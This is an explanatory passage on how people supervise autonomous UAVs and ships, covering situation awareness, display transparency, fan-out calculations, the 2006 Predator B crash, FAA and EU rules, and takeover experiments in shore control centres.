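# Transparency for human supervisors of UAVs and autonomous ships

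## What is the human supervision problem?

Unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) and some ships carry software that plans routes, avoids obstacles and runs parts of a mission without a person at the controls. People are still responsible for what these vehicles do, so their work has moved from steering to supervising. They set the goals, watch the software and step in when it goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of work in process plants and cockpits for decades, and have repeatedly found that even skilled and motivated people struggle with it.

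Suppose one operator has four UAVs searching a river valley for a missing walker. The planning software proposes sending two aircraft upstream, returning a third to recharge, and having the fourth circle above a ridge to relay the others' radio signals. The new routes appear on a map beside an approval button. The plan may be excellent, but the map does not show whether it relies on an outdated wind forecast. If it does, the two aircraft sent upstream will not have enough charge to come back.

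*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents a display concept for a navigator overseeing a collision avoidance system (CAS), software that detects a risk of collision and plans a manoeuvre to avoid it. In one scenario, the radar screen shows another ship approaching head-on. The software has drawn the track that the navigator's own ship will follow, in three six-minute steps, and the letters "GW" show that the plan is to give way. The ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard (right), and the navigator has to decide whether to let it.

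### What the supervisor has to know

The software in both scenes is an agent, meaning that it analyses a situation and recommends or takes actions. The person exercises supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, instead of steering continuously. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work with AI systems, adds diagnosis to the supervisor's duties, because a supervisor must identify a fault before correcting it.

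All of this depends on situation awareness, a term that human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988. The National Academies divide her definition into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. In the river search, an operator at level 1 sees that one aircraft has 30 per cent of its charge left. At level 2, the operator understands that the return flight against the wind needs more than that, and at level 3 foresees that the aircraft will come down on the far bank. Even if every number on the screen is accurate, the operator may not get beyond level 1.

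Transparency means showing the operator what the agent perceives, what it is doing, and what it intends and expects, for example with the track on the radar screen. Explainability means giving the reasons the agent chose one action over another, such as why the ship will turn instead of slowing down. Usage varies. The National Academies treat explainability as one part of transparency. They call the other part, the live picture of what the system is doing, "display transparency".

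The purpose of both is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single score for correct decisions can hide a failure to do this. If nine plans in ten are sound, an operator who approves everything decides correctly nine times in ten but never catches a bad plan. Automation complacency, in which a person checks a system too little because they assume it is right, produces that record. Distrust is also a problem because it leads operators to reject good plans, and it can continue after its cause is gone. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report that Endsley signed as chief scientist, people lose trust in a system quickly after a failure and regain it slowly.

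### Why watching is hard

When something goes wrong, the supervisor must notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act in the time left. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation undermines each of these steps. The paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates everything that can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are usually the harder ones.

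A supervisor must first notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that watching for rare abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that alarms must do it, which leaves open the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they notice a fault, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic system can also mask a fault by compensating for a drift, which holds the readings steady until the system can no longer correct it. By then the operator has little time left to respond.

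Supervisors can miss faults when they are busy, as well as when they are bored on a quiet ship's watch. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An operator who studies the video from one UAV while software flies three others is working under these conditions.

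Supervisors need time to understand what a system is doing. A person in manual control keeps a current picture of the process in mind, including predictions and half-finished decisions as well as readings. Bainbridge reports that plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build this picture before taking over. A supervisor just called in by an alarm has to act with a much less complete picture. Running a chemical plant is only loosely comparable to navigating ship traffic, but the whole planned track in van de Merwe and colleagues' display covers only 18 minutes. Supervisors who pay attention may still not understand the system. The U.S. Air Force notes that even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their automated navigation and guidance systems.

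Bainbridge's hardest argument concerns the next step, deciding. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgement was not good enough, a human has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting its answer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is strongest for an agent that optimises routes for many aircraft at once, where no operator could work out the answer independently. It is weaker for the ship's turn, because a trained navigator knows the traffic rules and can check a single manoeuvre against them.

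A recommendation also changes the judgement of the person who receives it. The U.S. Air Force report explains that people combine the advice with what they already know, so a faulty aid makes a mistake more likely, and the decision may take longer because they have more to consider. Systems that criticise a plan after the person has made it have worked better, since they cannot bias the person's first judgement towards the computer's answer. Checking everything independently does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

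Then the supervisor has to act, perhaps by taking manual control. Physical skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of corrections, and a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge of what to do in unusual situations fades in the same way. Yet operators usually take over when conditions are abnormal and require more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

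Endsley returned to the problem in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of some four decades of research on people and automation. She describes the out-of-the-loop problem as a loss of awareness and readiness to act in people who only monitor, which makes them slow to detect a fault and then slow to understand it. Her central claim, the "automation conundrum", is that adding automation and making it more reliable makes its overseers less likely to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Complacency, excessive trust and boredom all contribute, and according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), all three get worse as automation improves.

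Despite the conundrum, more automation can still be safer overall. The National Academies quote a finding, called the "lumberjack effect", that more automation gives better results when all is well but may give worse ones when it fails, because people have come to depend on it. A fleet could therefore have fewer accidents overall but supervisors who are nearly useless in those that remain. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad those accidents are and whether the fleet's safety case counts the supervisor as a working safeguard.

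Bainbridge emphasizes lost skill and an impossible role, while Endsley puts more weight on what the designer can change. The U.S. Air Force report lists three causes of the out-of-the-loop problem: interfaces with too little information and feedback, tasks that demand long monitoring, and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Transparency directly addresses the first cause but does much less for the other two. Bainbridge had already considered displays that show the correct values beside the actual ones, and she objected that the operator will not watch the screen if failure is very unlikely. Under the *Automation* standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designers should give users an active role at every level of automation because awareness of the system's state "cannot be sustained passively".

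### Approving a plan and interrupting one

The operator with the map approves a plan in advance. Once the aircraft have set off, the same operator must be ready to intervene. The main difference between these tasks is that a plan does not start until the operator approves it, but once started, it continues unless the operator intervenes.

| | Approval in advance | Intervention under way |
|---|---|---|
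| If the supervisor does nothing | The plan does not start | The plan continues |
| What sets the time limit | Mostly the urgency of the mission | The movement of the vehicle and whatever is near it |
| Question to answer | Is this plan good enough, and is there a better one? | Is this still going as expected, and can I change it in time? |
| Information needed | Goal and constraints, age and quality of the data, rejected alternatives and the reasons, expected result and its uncertainty | Present and next action, departures from the plan, state of sensors and link, time left, means of taking over |

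The National Academies committee also distinguishes between explanations and live displays. Extensive explanations suit quieter periods, such as before a decision on a recommended course of action or during a review afterwards. Under time pressure, people rely mainly on what the display currently shows, and earlier explanations help because they have improved people's understanding of how the system works. The committee presents this as its own opinion, not as an experimental result. The distinction fits the two tasks well, because asking why the system chose a plan is reasonable before take-off but often useless ten seconds before a collision.

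Before intervening, a supervisor needs to compare what is happening with what should be happening. The prototype in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) has a view for this, which lists each active UAV's progress through its tasks alongside maps of where the aircraft are. Designers also have to decide in advance when an explanation should lead to action. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) gives them questions about when people would want the agent to explain itself, what the explanation must contain, and when a person might override the decision after reading it.

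The ship's turn falls between the two tasks. The navigator sees the manoeuvre before it begins, as in approval, but if the software starts the turn unless someone objects, not responding counts as consent. A designer who wants a true approval step must make the system wait for an answer, but waiting is also a choice because the other ship continues to approach.

Some failures develop too fast for a person to respond. Bainbridge thought manual action workable when an operator has several minutes to find out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and for those in between, well-rehearsed reactions can give the operator more time. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, for example, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery without needing the pilot's approval, and then returns control to the pilot.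 The National Academies use "on the loop" for operations so fast or so numerous that nobody expects people to step in before an error occurs. The supervisor can only switch the system off or change its behaviour for the next time.

### In the air and at sea

The clearest difference between the two settings is the time available to react. Two ships 9 nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, have eighteen minutes before they meet. Two small UAVs 300 metres apart, flying towards each other at 15 metres per second each, have ten seconds. Software has to avoid that collision, while the operator makes decisions about the mission, such as which area to search next or which aircraft to bring home.

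The number of vehicles has the same effect. A UAV supervisor may have to watch a whole team, although *GURU* (2026) notes that US civil rules allow one person to fly only one small aircraft at a time without a waiver. The same paper describes trials by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, at times with communications offline and GPS unavailable. While communications are down, the supervisor cannot see or correct what the aircraft are doing, so the approval given beforehand has to cover whatever they may meet. This is a constant concern for military UAVs because of jamming and interference. Navigators in a remote operations centre on shore also depend on a communications link, unlike those on a ship's bridge.

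Traffic is harder to manage at sea than in the air. A ship shares the water with vessels under other people's command, and everyone relies on the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, to predict what the others will do. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must keep its course and speed unless the give-way vessel fails to act. An overtaking vessel gives way to the one it overtakes. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. These roles complicate intervention, because a cautious supervisor who steers a stand-on vessel away early may turn it into the path of a ship that was about to give way correctly.

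Navigators judge such encounters largely by the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance that two vessels will reach if they follow their present or planned tracks. For straight tracks at constant speed, let **r** be the other ship's position and **v** its velocity, both relative to one's own ship. The two are closest after t = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**), and the CPA is the length of **r** + t**v**. At 15 knots, a ship that turns 12 degrees is about 0.3 nautical miles off its original track after six minutes. The navigator in the opening scene has to judge whether that is far enough and whether the other crew will notice such a small turn, since the COLREGs call for course changes to be readily apparent where circumstances allow.

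Training also differs. Van de Merwe and colleagues checked their display concepts with licensed navigators, who already knew how to do the software's job by hand. UAV research draws on a more mixed group. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) showed mission videos to online workers with no drone expertise and to seven people with flying experience, including certified pilots, hobbyists and drone researchers. Novices may miss a bad plan because they have no experience of planning missions themselves. Experienced navigators start with an advantage, but Bainbridge expected this kind of advantage to fade once the software does the steering.

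## How do people supervise UAVs, and how many at once?

A UAV operator works at a ground control station, which may be a tablet, a desk with several monitors or a cabin with two seats. The station receives the aircraft's position, speed, remaining fuel or charge and camera picture over a radio or satellite link, and sends commands back. A pilot on board can feel vibration and hear an engine stop, but a UAV operator learns of such things only if the station displays them.

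### What stays with the person

In manual piloting, the operator continuously corrects the aircraft's path with a stick and throttle. Any delay in the link makes this harder, because the picture shows where the aircraft was a moment ago. One aircraft takes up nearly all of one person's attention, and larger UAVs often need a second person to operate the camera.

With waypoint control, the operator enters a list of positions, usually with an altitude and speed for each, and the autopilot flies from one to the next. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, built a simulated reconnaissance aircraft that flies this way. One part of its software creates and follows the route, and another moves the controls to keep the aircraft on it. The operator of such an aircraft no longer steers, but still has to interpret the camera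 picture and judge whether the route makes sense as the weather, traffic and remaining charge change.

A planning agent also plans the routes. The operator gives it a goal, such as an area to search, and limits, such as a minimum battery charge for the return flight, and the agent decides which aircraft does what. The operator still judges the plan and deals with anything the agent does not take into account, such as a rescue helicopter that has just entered the valley.

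Control stations differ in how much of the plan a person can change. Lim and colleagues describe a prototype from the US Naval Postgraduate School with three modes. In the manual mode, operators assign every task themselves. In the interactive mode, they can rearrange assignments with help from an auction algorithm, in which vehicles in effect bid for tasks. In the fully automatic mode, they can only watch, which falls short of supervisory control because they cannot correct a bad assignment.

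An operator may switch between these kinds of work within minutes. Someone supervising six aircraft through a planning agent may have to enter new waypoints for one of them by hand while the other five fly unattended. How many aircraft one person can supervise depends largely on how long each can safely fly unattended.

### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles that one operator can handle at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), estimated it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle runs acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the vehicle before it can run unattended again. The estimate is

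FO = NT/IT + 1

The fraction is the number of other vehicles the operator can deal with while the first runs unattended, and the 1 is the first vehicle. Suppose each UAV in a search can fly for 60 seconds before it needs a decision, and each decision takes 15 seconds. The operator can deal with four other aircraft in those 60 seconds, so the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. With five aircraft, the operator returns to each one every 75 seconds and has no free time.

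Real operators do not start on a vehicle the instant it needs them. They may be busy with another one, or may not have noticed. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), therefore added waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits 10 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from 5 to 60/(15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4, so in practice one person can supervise three aircraft.

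The first formula overstates capacity because it works only if the calls for help are evenly spaced. Suppose the wind changes and all five aircraft need new routes at the same moment. The operator deals with the first immediately, while the others wait 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds on routes that no longer suit the wind. With three aircraft, the average wait would be 15 seconds, and the second formula then gives 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. If calls always came simultaneously, this operator could therefore handle at most three aircraft.

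Calls also bunch by chance. Suppose neglect and interaction times still average 60 and 15 seconds but vary randomly, following the exponential distribution that simple queueing models use. With five aircraft, each call waits about 19 seconds on average, although the operator is idle for a fifth of the time. A manager who sees this idle time might add a sixth aircraft, which would raise the average wait to about 27 seconds. Adding waiting time to the formula corrects for this only if someone has measured the wait with the right number of aircraft, because the wait grows as aircraft are added.

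Neglect time is also imprecise because it depends on what counts as running "acceptably". A UAV mapping empty farmland can drift off its track for much longer than one inspecting a power line, and a mixed team has no single neglect time. The formulas are useful for comparing two stations or two ways of working, but they are a weak basis for deciding how many aircraft one person can safely supervise.

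### What a display does to the numbers

A display can shorten the wait by making it obvious which aircraft needs attention first, and shorten the interaction by putting the cause of the problem next to the controls that would fix it. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) gives the example of a drone's endurance, meaning how much longer it can fly. A station can draw endurance as a battery symbol or as an ellipse on the map that encloses everywhere the drone can still go. The operator can see whether a new route stays inside the ellipse, but has to work out from the battery symbol whether the route is within reach.

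Reading more information can lengthen the interaction too. Suppose a panel showing the agent's reasons adds 5 seconds to each decision in the example with 10 seconds of waiting. The fan-out falls from 3.4 to 60/(20 + 10) + 1 = 3. If the panel also helps the operator anticipate problems, so that the wait shrinks to 2 seconds, the fan-out rises to 60/(20 + 2) + 1 = 3.7. With neglect time unchanged, the panel raises the fan-out only if it cuts waiting time by more than the reading time it adds.

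These calculations don't measure the quality of the operator's decisions. An operator who approves every plan after 3 seconds without reading it has a fan-out of 60/3 + 1 = 21, which looks like excellent performance but is automation complacency. A study that reports a higher fan-out therefore also has to report how many decisions were right.

### A test with six UAVs

Lim and colleagues recruited 30 people at a South Korean university, 15 men and 15 women with an average age of 23, and had each of them supervise six simulated UAVs from a desk with four monitors. The aircraft flew their routes by themselves. Whenever one entered a mission zone, the operator had until it left to look for a target in a photograph and click one of two buttons to indicate whether the target was there. Some missions were reconnaissance and others were strikes. Each session lasted about 10 minutes and contained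 170 missions.

Everyone used two versions of the station. The conventional one showed the time remaining for each UAV as a bar that never changed colour. The adaptive one turned the bar and that UAV's control panel red when 5 seconds or less remained, and displayed the remaining time on the panel. It also picked out the UAV to deal with first, using an algorithm that combined the state of the missions with eye-tracking data on where the operator was looking.

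| Average per operator | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Time per mission | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Missions completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Missions completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. Two percentage points of 170 missions is between three and four missions. Lim and colleagues calculated fan-out by dividing the total time available for the missions by the total time operators took over them, which is not Olsen and Goodrich's formula. A result near 3 therefore does not mean that the operators could manage only three of their six aircraft. The available time works out at roughly 9.6 seconds per mission with either station, so the gain in fan-out is mostly the gain in speed expressed another way.

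The table also shows that operators got about 93 per cent of their completed missions right with each station, and about 12 wrong per session. The adaptive station helped them reach more photographs in time but did not measurably improve their judgement of what the photographs showed. This is unsurprising, since its additions concerned only which aircraft to look at and how soon.

Participants rated the colour change on the control panels the most helpful addition, giving it an average of 1.27 on a scale where zero meant irrelevant. The algorithm's choice of aircraft scored 0.40. One participant said the time limit was so short that it forced total concentration on the mission. At about 3 seconds per mission, operators were busy for about nine-tenths of the session with the conventional station, leaving little time to consider advice.

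In the description of the procedure, the volunteers used the conventional station first, but in the results section, the order of the sessions is random. If everyone did start with the conventional station, practice could account for some of the improvement. The volunteers were also students, not professional operators, and the task did not require them to diagnose a fault.

Capacity also depends on the task. In an earlier US Naval Research Laboratory experiment, summarised by Lim and colleagues, one operator guided five UAVs to deliver cargo while keeping them out of danger areas. Operators could handle more UAVs when the researchers made the scenario easier. A fan-out measured in one kind of mission is therefore a poor guide to fan-out in another, and an even poorer guide to fan-out in an emergency.

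### An emergency at one console

The crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 shows how much attention a single aircraft can demand. US Customs and Border Protection was using the large UAV to patrol the border, and the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a second person operated the camera from the other.

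During the flight the pilot's console locked up, and he moved control of the aircraft to the camera operator's console. While that console ran the camera, one of its levers adjusted the iris, which controls how much light enters the lens. After the switch, the same lever controlled the engine, and it was in the position that cuts off the fuel. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before switching, but he did not, and the engine stopped.

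The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not work out why. He then shut off the ground station's transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure. Without engine power, it kept descending and crashed, injuring no one. The Board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, together with the absence of the instructor who should have been present. It also criticised the repeated console lock-ups, which nobody had resolved.

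The pilot saw the symptom but did not know its cause, so he had reached level 1 situation awareness of the altitude without reaching level 2. A prominent message that the lever had closed the fuel valve might have led him straight to the remedy. A better design would have prevented the mistake, for example by refusing the transfer until the levers matched. If he had been responsible for four more aircraft, they would have flown unattended while he searched for the cause.

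### The rules on one person and many aircraft

*Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (2016), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits each pilot or visual observer to one small drone at a time. One FAA waiver lifts the limit for both roles and also allows flights over people and moving vehicles.

Drone delivery has no common ratio of aircraft to pilots. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, a company must go through air carrier certification and obtain an exemption or waiver to deliver packages beyond visual line of sight, where the operator cannot see the aircraft. Each approval has its own terms, so permission for one company to give a pilot a certain number of aircraft does not extend to its competitors. When UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, asked the FAA in March 2023 to amend its exemption, the request concerned five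 numbered conditions, the last of which was number 63.

The FAA wants to replace this patchwork with a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight, and published a proposal on 7 August 2025. By law it had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the text had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July. The proposal is therefore a guide to the FAA's intentions and not yet law. In January 2026, the agency reopened public comments on right of way and how aircraft broadcast their position, but not on the number of aircraft per person.

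The FAA's proposal contains no fixed ratio of drones to people. Its *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight") says the agency will evaluate plans to fly several drones case by case. At companies that hold an operating certificate, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. Some of the proposed permits would limit the number of aircraft a company operates, but this would not limit the number per person, because the company could assign the same fleet to one coordinator or ten.

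The limit per person is a matter of judgement. Under the proposal, as summarised in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company must not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage under normal and emergency conditions. Including emergencies makes this much stricter than an ordinary fan-out estimate. The operator in the invented example could handle five aircraft under normal conditions. If a fault reduced neglect time to 15 seconds and raised interaction time to 30 seconds, the fan-out would be 15/30 + 1 = 1.5. Taken literally, the requirement would mean the company had to assign that operator one aircraft, or show that the others could fly safely without supervision while the operator dealt with the fault.

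The FAA is relying on the second of these. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the proposal, in which the agency argues that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking as the industry depends more on technology to keep flights safe. Coordinators would give high-level commands through the automated system rather than fly the aircraft themselves. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many operators and industry groups objected in their comments that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground companies whose skilled pilots now keep direct control.

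Their objection is strong for a pilot who regularly flies one aircraft and keeps in practice. It is weaker for someone watching twenty, who could take over only one at a time and whose manual skill would fade, as Bainbridge described. A coordinator without a stick must still intervene, but can only order a drone to hold, land or return. The coordinator therefore needs to know which of those commands will still work after a given failure, and has no other way to control the drone if the station shows this wrongly.

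The European Union also decides such cases individually. Under its Regulation 2019/947, most flights beyond visual line of sight belong to a "specific" category, in which the operator submits a risk assessment and the national aviation authority decides whether to authorise the operation and on what terms. Operators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method. The United Kingdom kept the EU's categories when it left and adopted its own version of SORA in 2025. One of SORA's safety objectives requires a human-factors evaluation to have found the control station's interface appropriate for the mission, so an applicant who wants one person to supervise ten aircraft has to justify the interface as well as the number of aircraft.

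## How do people supervise autonomous ships?

A UAV's operator always works away from the aircraft, but a ship's supervisor may still be on the bridge while a CAS proposes or carries out the turns. Other supervisors work in a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. A navigator on the bridge can look out of the window and take the controls at once, whereas an operator in the ROC has only the information the ship transmits and may have several ships to watch.

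### On the bridge

Norwegian car ferries brought automated sailing into everyday service with the crew still on the bridge. Kongsberg Maritime, which makes ship control systems, divides a crossing into five steps: leaving the quay, accelerating, sailing at constant speed, slowing down and manoeuvring into the berth. Kongsberg's *The pioneer trail* reports that the Autocrossing system on the ferry *Gloppefjord* handles the middle three steps and leaves docking to the crew. The system on another ferry, *Bastø Fosen VI*, also docks the ship, and it starts at the press of a button. Riviera's *The world's first adaptive ferry transit has been conducted during normal service* reports that the ferry consistently arrived within two seconds of schedule during trials.

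Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *From captain to button-presser*, interviewed five operators of ferries that had recently received automated navigation technology. The operators felt they were moving into a backup role. They pressed a button to start the automation and stopped it when something went wrong. The researchers found that this shift led to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and friction within the organisation, although the automation was meant to improve performance and safety.

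Five interviews are too few to show how common these effects are, and operators' accounts of fading skill don't measure how much skill they lost. But the interviews were with working ferry crews, who described much of what Bainbridge had predicted almost forty years earlier based on process plants.

Another concern is the captain's authority. Norwegian SciTech News reports that Asbjørn Lein Aalberg interviewed 31 seafarers on highly automated passenger ferries. He thinks seafarers' scepticism has less to do with losing their jobs than with changes in the work, and that captains would feel very uncertain if their position lost its independence. This could affect safety, because a captain who is unsure whether the company wants anyone to overrule the automation may wait too long to do it.

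### One watch ashore

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. It describes the shore operator as switching back and forth between remote supervision, which means monitoring the ship and intervening only when necessary, and remote control, which means steering it in real time.

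An operator starting a watch over three cargo ships might first hear from the previous operator where each ship is, what the weather is doing and which equipment has been giving trouble. After that there may be little to do for hours. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, is developing a system for this kind of supervision with Kongsberg. According to its account, *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the screens show only the most critical information in normal operation so that one crew can monitor several ships.

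Then one ship detects a ferry crossing from starboard and sends an alert. The screens switch to a full view of that ship. In the loop Zhang and colleagues describe, the software first has a fixed time to find its own solution. Meanwhile, the operator can work out where the ferry is heading, which vessel must give way and whether there is room to turn.

If the software proposes a turn, the operator accepts or overrides it. If it proposes nothing, the operator has to make a plan. The operator then consults a group leader and acts. After a takeover, the operator controls the ship's rudder and engine over the link until the danger has passed. Before returning the ship to supervision, the operator needs to check that the software has resumed the right route. Meanwhile, the other two ships sail on with nobody watching them.

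SINTEF's solution to simultaneous alerts is to transfer responsibility for a ship to another shore crew. This avoids the queue that builds up when several UAVs need help at once. However, the second crew takes over at the most difficult moment, knowing little about the ship, and the company has to keep enough people free to step in.

Zhang and colleagues list five ways in which an encounter can go:

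| Who detects the danger | What the software proposes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A manoeuvre, which the operator accepts | The software carries it out |
| Software | A manoeuvre, which the operator rejects | The operator takes over |
| Software | Nothing | The operator takes over |
| Operator only | Nothing | The operator takes over |
| Nobody | Nothing | The hazard goes unnoticed |

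Some centres may expect operators to assess the incoming information themselves and decide whether to intervene. Others may let them stand by until the software signals that they need to step in. Standing by is less tiring, but it means operators can't catch a danger the software has missed.

### What the operator loses ashore

Like UAV operators, navigators ashore can no longer feel the vehicle move or hear its engine. Zhang and colleagues call these cues, together with the view outside, "ship sense". Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, argues that without physical cues, operators depend more on the technology. They also lose a way of checking it, and may have no other. A navigator on board who feels a vibration that the instruments do not register has a reason to doubt the instruments.

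Cameras replace only part of the view from a ship's bridge. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in a bridge simulator at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, that compared radar alone with radar plus a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was a more conservative but safer manoeuvre. The operator said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The test is thin evidence about operators in general, but it shows that what the station displays can change how an operator manoeuvres in the same encounter.

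A delay in the communication link matters more when other vessels are close. A ship at 15 knots travels nearly 8 metres in a second, so a one-second delay hardly matters when the nearest vessel is 3 nautical miles away, but it can matter in a narrow harbour. A weak link may also blur the picture enough to hide a small boat. If the link fails completely, a crew on board can take over, but an uncrewed ship needs a safe response of its own, such as stopping or holding its position, suited to its location.

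### From MUNIN to six ships per operator

The EU project MUNIN, which ran from 2012 to 2015, was an early attempt to work out what a shore centre would do. Its researchers planned a merchant ship that would sail itself for most of an ocean voyage while operators ashore monitored it and steered it remotely only in exceptional cases. They assumed that each operator could monitor more than one ship. They tested the idea in simulated scenarios with four master mariners and a ship's engineer, and found that the centre did not fully support operators' situation awareness. With only five participants, the trial could not establish how many ships one operator can safely monitor.

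Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six ships in open sea with little traffic. The operator spends about 10 minutes on each ship and so inspects each one once an hour. The fan-out formula for UAVs also gives six ships. Each ship runs for 50 minutes without attention and then needs 10 minutes of it, so the fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6.

In those 50 minutes, two ships approaching each other at 15 knots each would close a gap of 25 nautical miles. A vessel too far away to matter at one inspection could reach the ship before the next, so avoiding collisions would depend on the software and its alarms. The hourly inspection is better suited to slower problems, such as worsening weather or an overheating motor. Zhang and colleagues doubt that operators could cope with six ships, since operators struggle to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively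 with current interfaces.

### An experiment with seconds to spare

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) tested takeovers in a simulated shore centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Sixteen licensed navigators and sixteen people who regularly played video games supervised a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

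The researchers designed a scenario in which a sensible manoeuvre put the ferry in danger. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The software could deal with only one boat on a collision course, so the participant had to switch to manual control and move the ferry with a joystick to avoid a collision.

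The researchers compared five conditions:

| Condition | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over before the collision | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Workload | One ferry, fewer than 10 boats | Three ferries, 15 boats |
| Warning from the software | Yes | No |
| Monitoring before the danger arose | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Experience | Licensed navigator | Video game player |

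Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three ended in a collision afterwards. The time available had the largest effect on takeover performance, followed by workload and the warning. The length of monitoring mattered only in combination with the time available, and experience made no significant difference. Cheng and colleagues used the data to build a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions to the probabilities of different outcomes. Under the heavier workload, the modelled probability was 31 per cent for failing to take over and 15 per cent for failing in the manoeuvre that followed.

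Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Each participant completed a handover, in which the software detected the problem and passed control to the operator, and then a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the problem. Performance was worse when participants supervised three vessels, had 20 seconds to respond or lacked a decision support system. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This agreement adds little confidence because the two papers share authors, a laboratory, a sample size and nearly all their conditions, and almost certainly describe the same participants.

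In Cheng and colleagues' design, participants with three ferries also had to follow more traffic, so either the extra ferries or the extra traffic could have caused the additional failures. The result for experience also does not mean that a ROC can do without trained navigators, because moving a small ferry out of the way with a joystick makes little use of a navigator's knowledge of the COLREGs. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

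The researchers also made the task easier by telling participants to keep watching the screens and making sure that they could see and hear the takeover request. They left two possible errors out of the analysis, failing to monitor the screens and missing an alarm, although both are plausible late in a quiet watch. Even the longer monitoring period was only 30 minutes, which is about when attention began to fail in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited.

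The operator of a large cargo ship usually has more warning than the operator of a canal ferry, but the cargo ship also takes much longer to turn or stop. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues) uses expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely. Expert estimates are a reasonable start, but experts have hardly any real takeovers to base them on.

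### Where human errors concentrate

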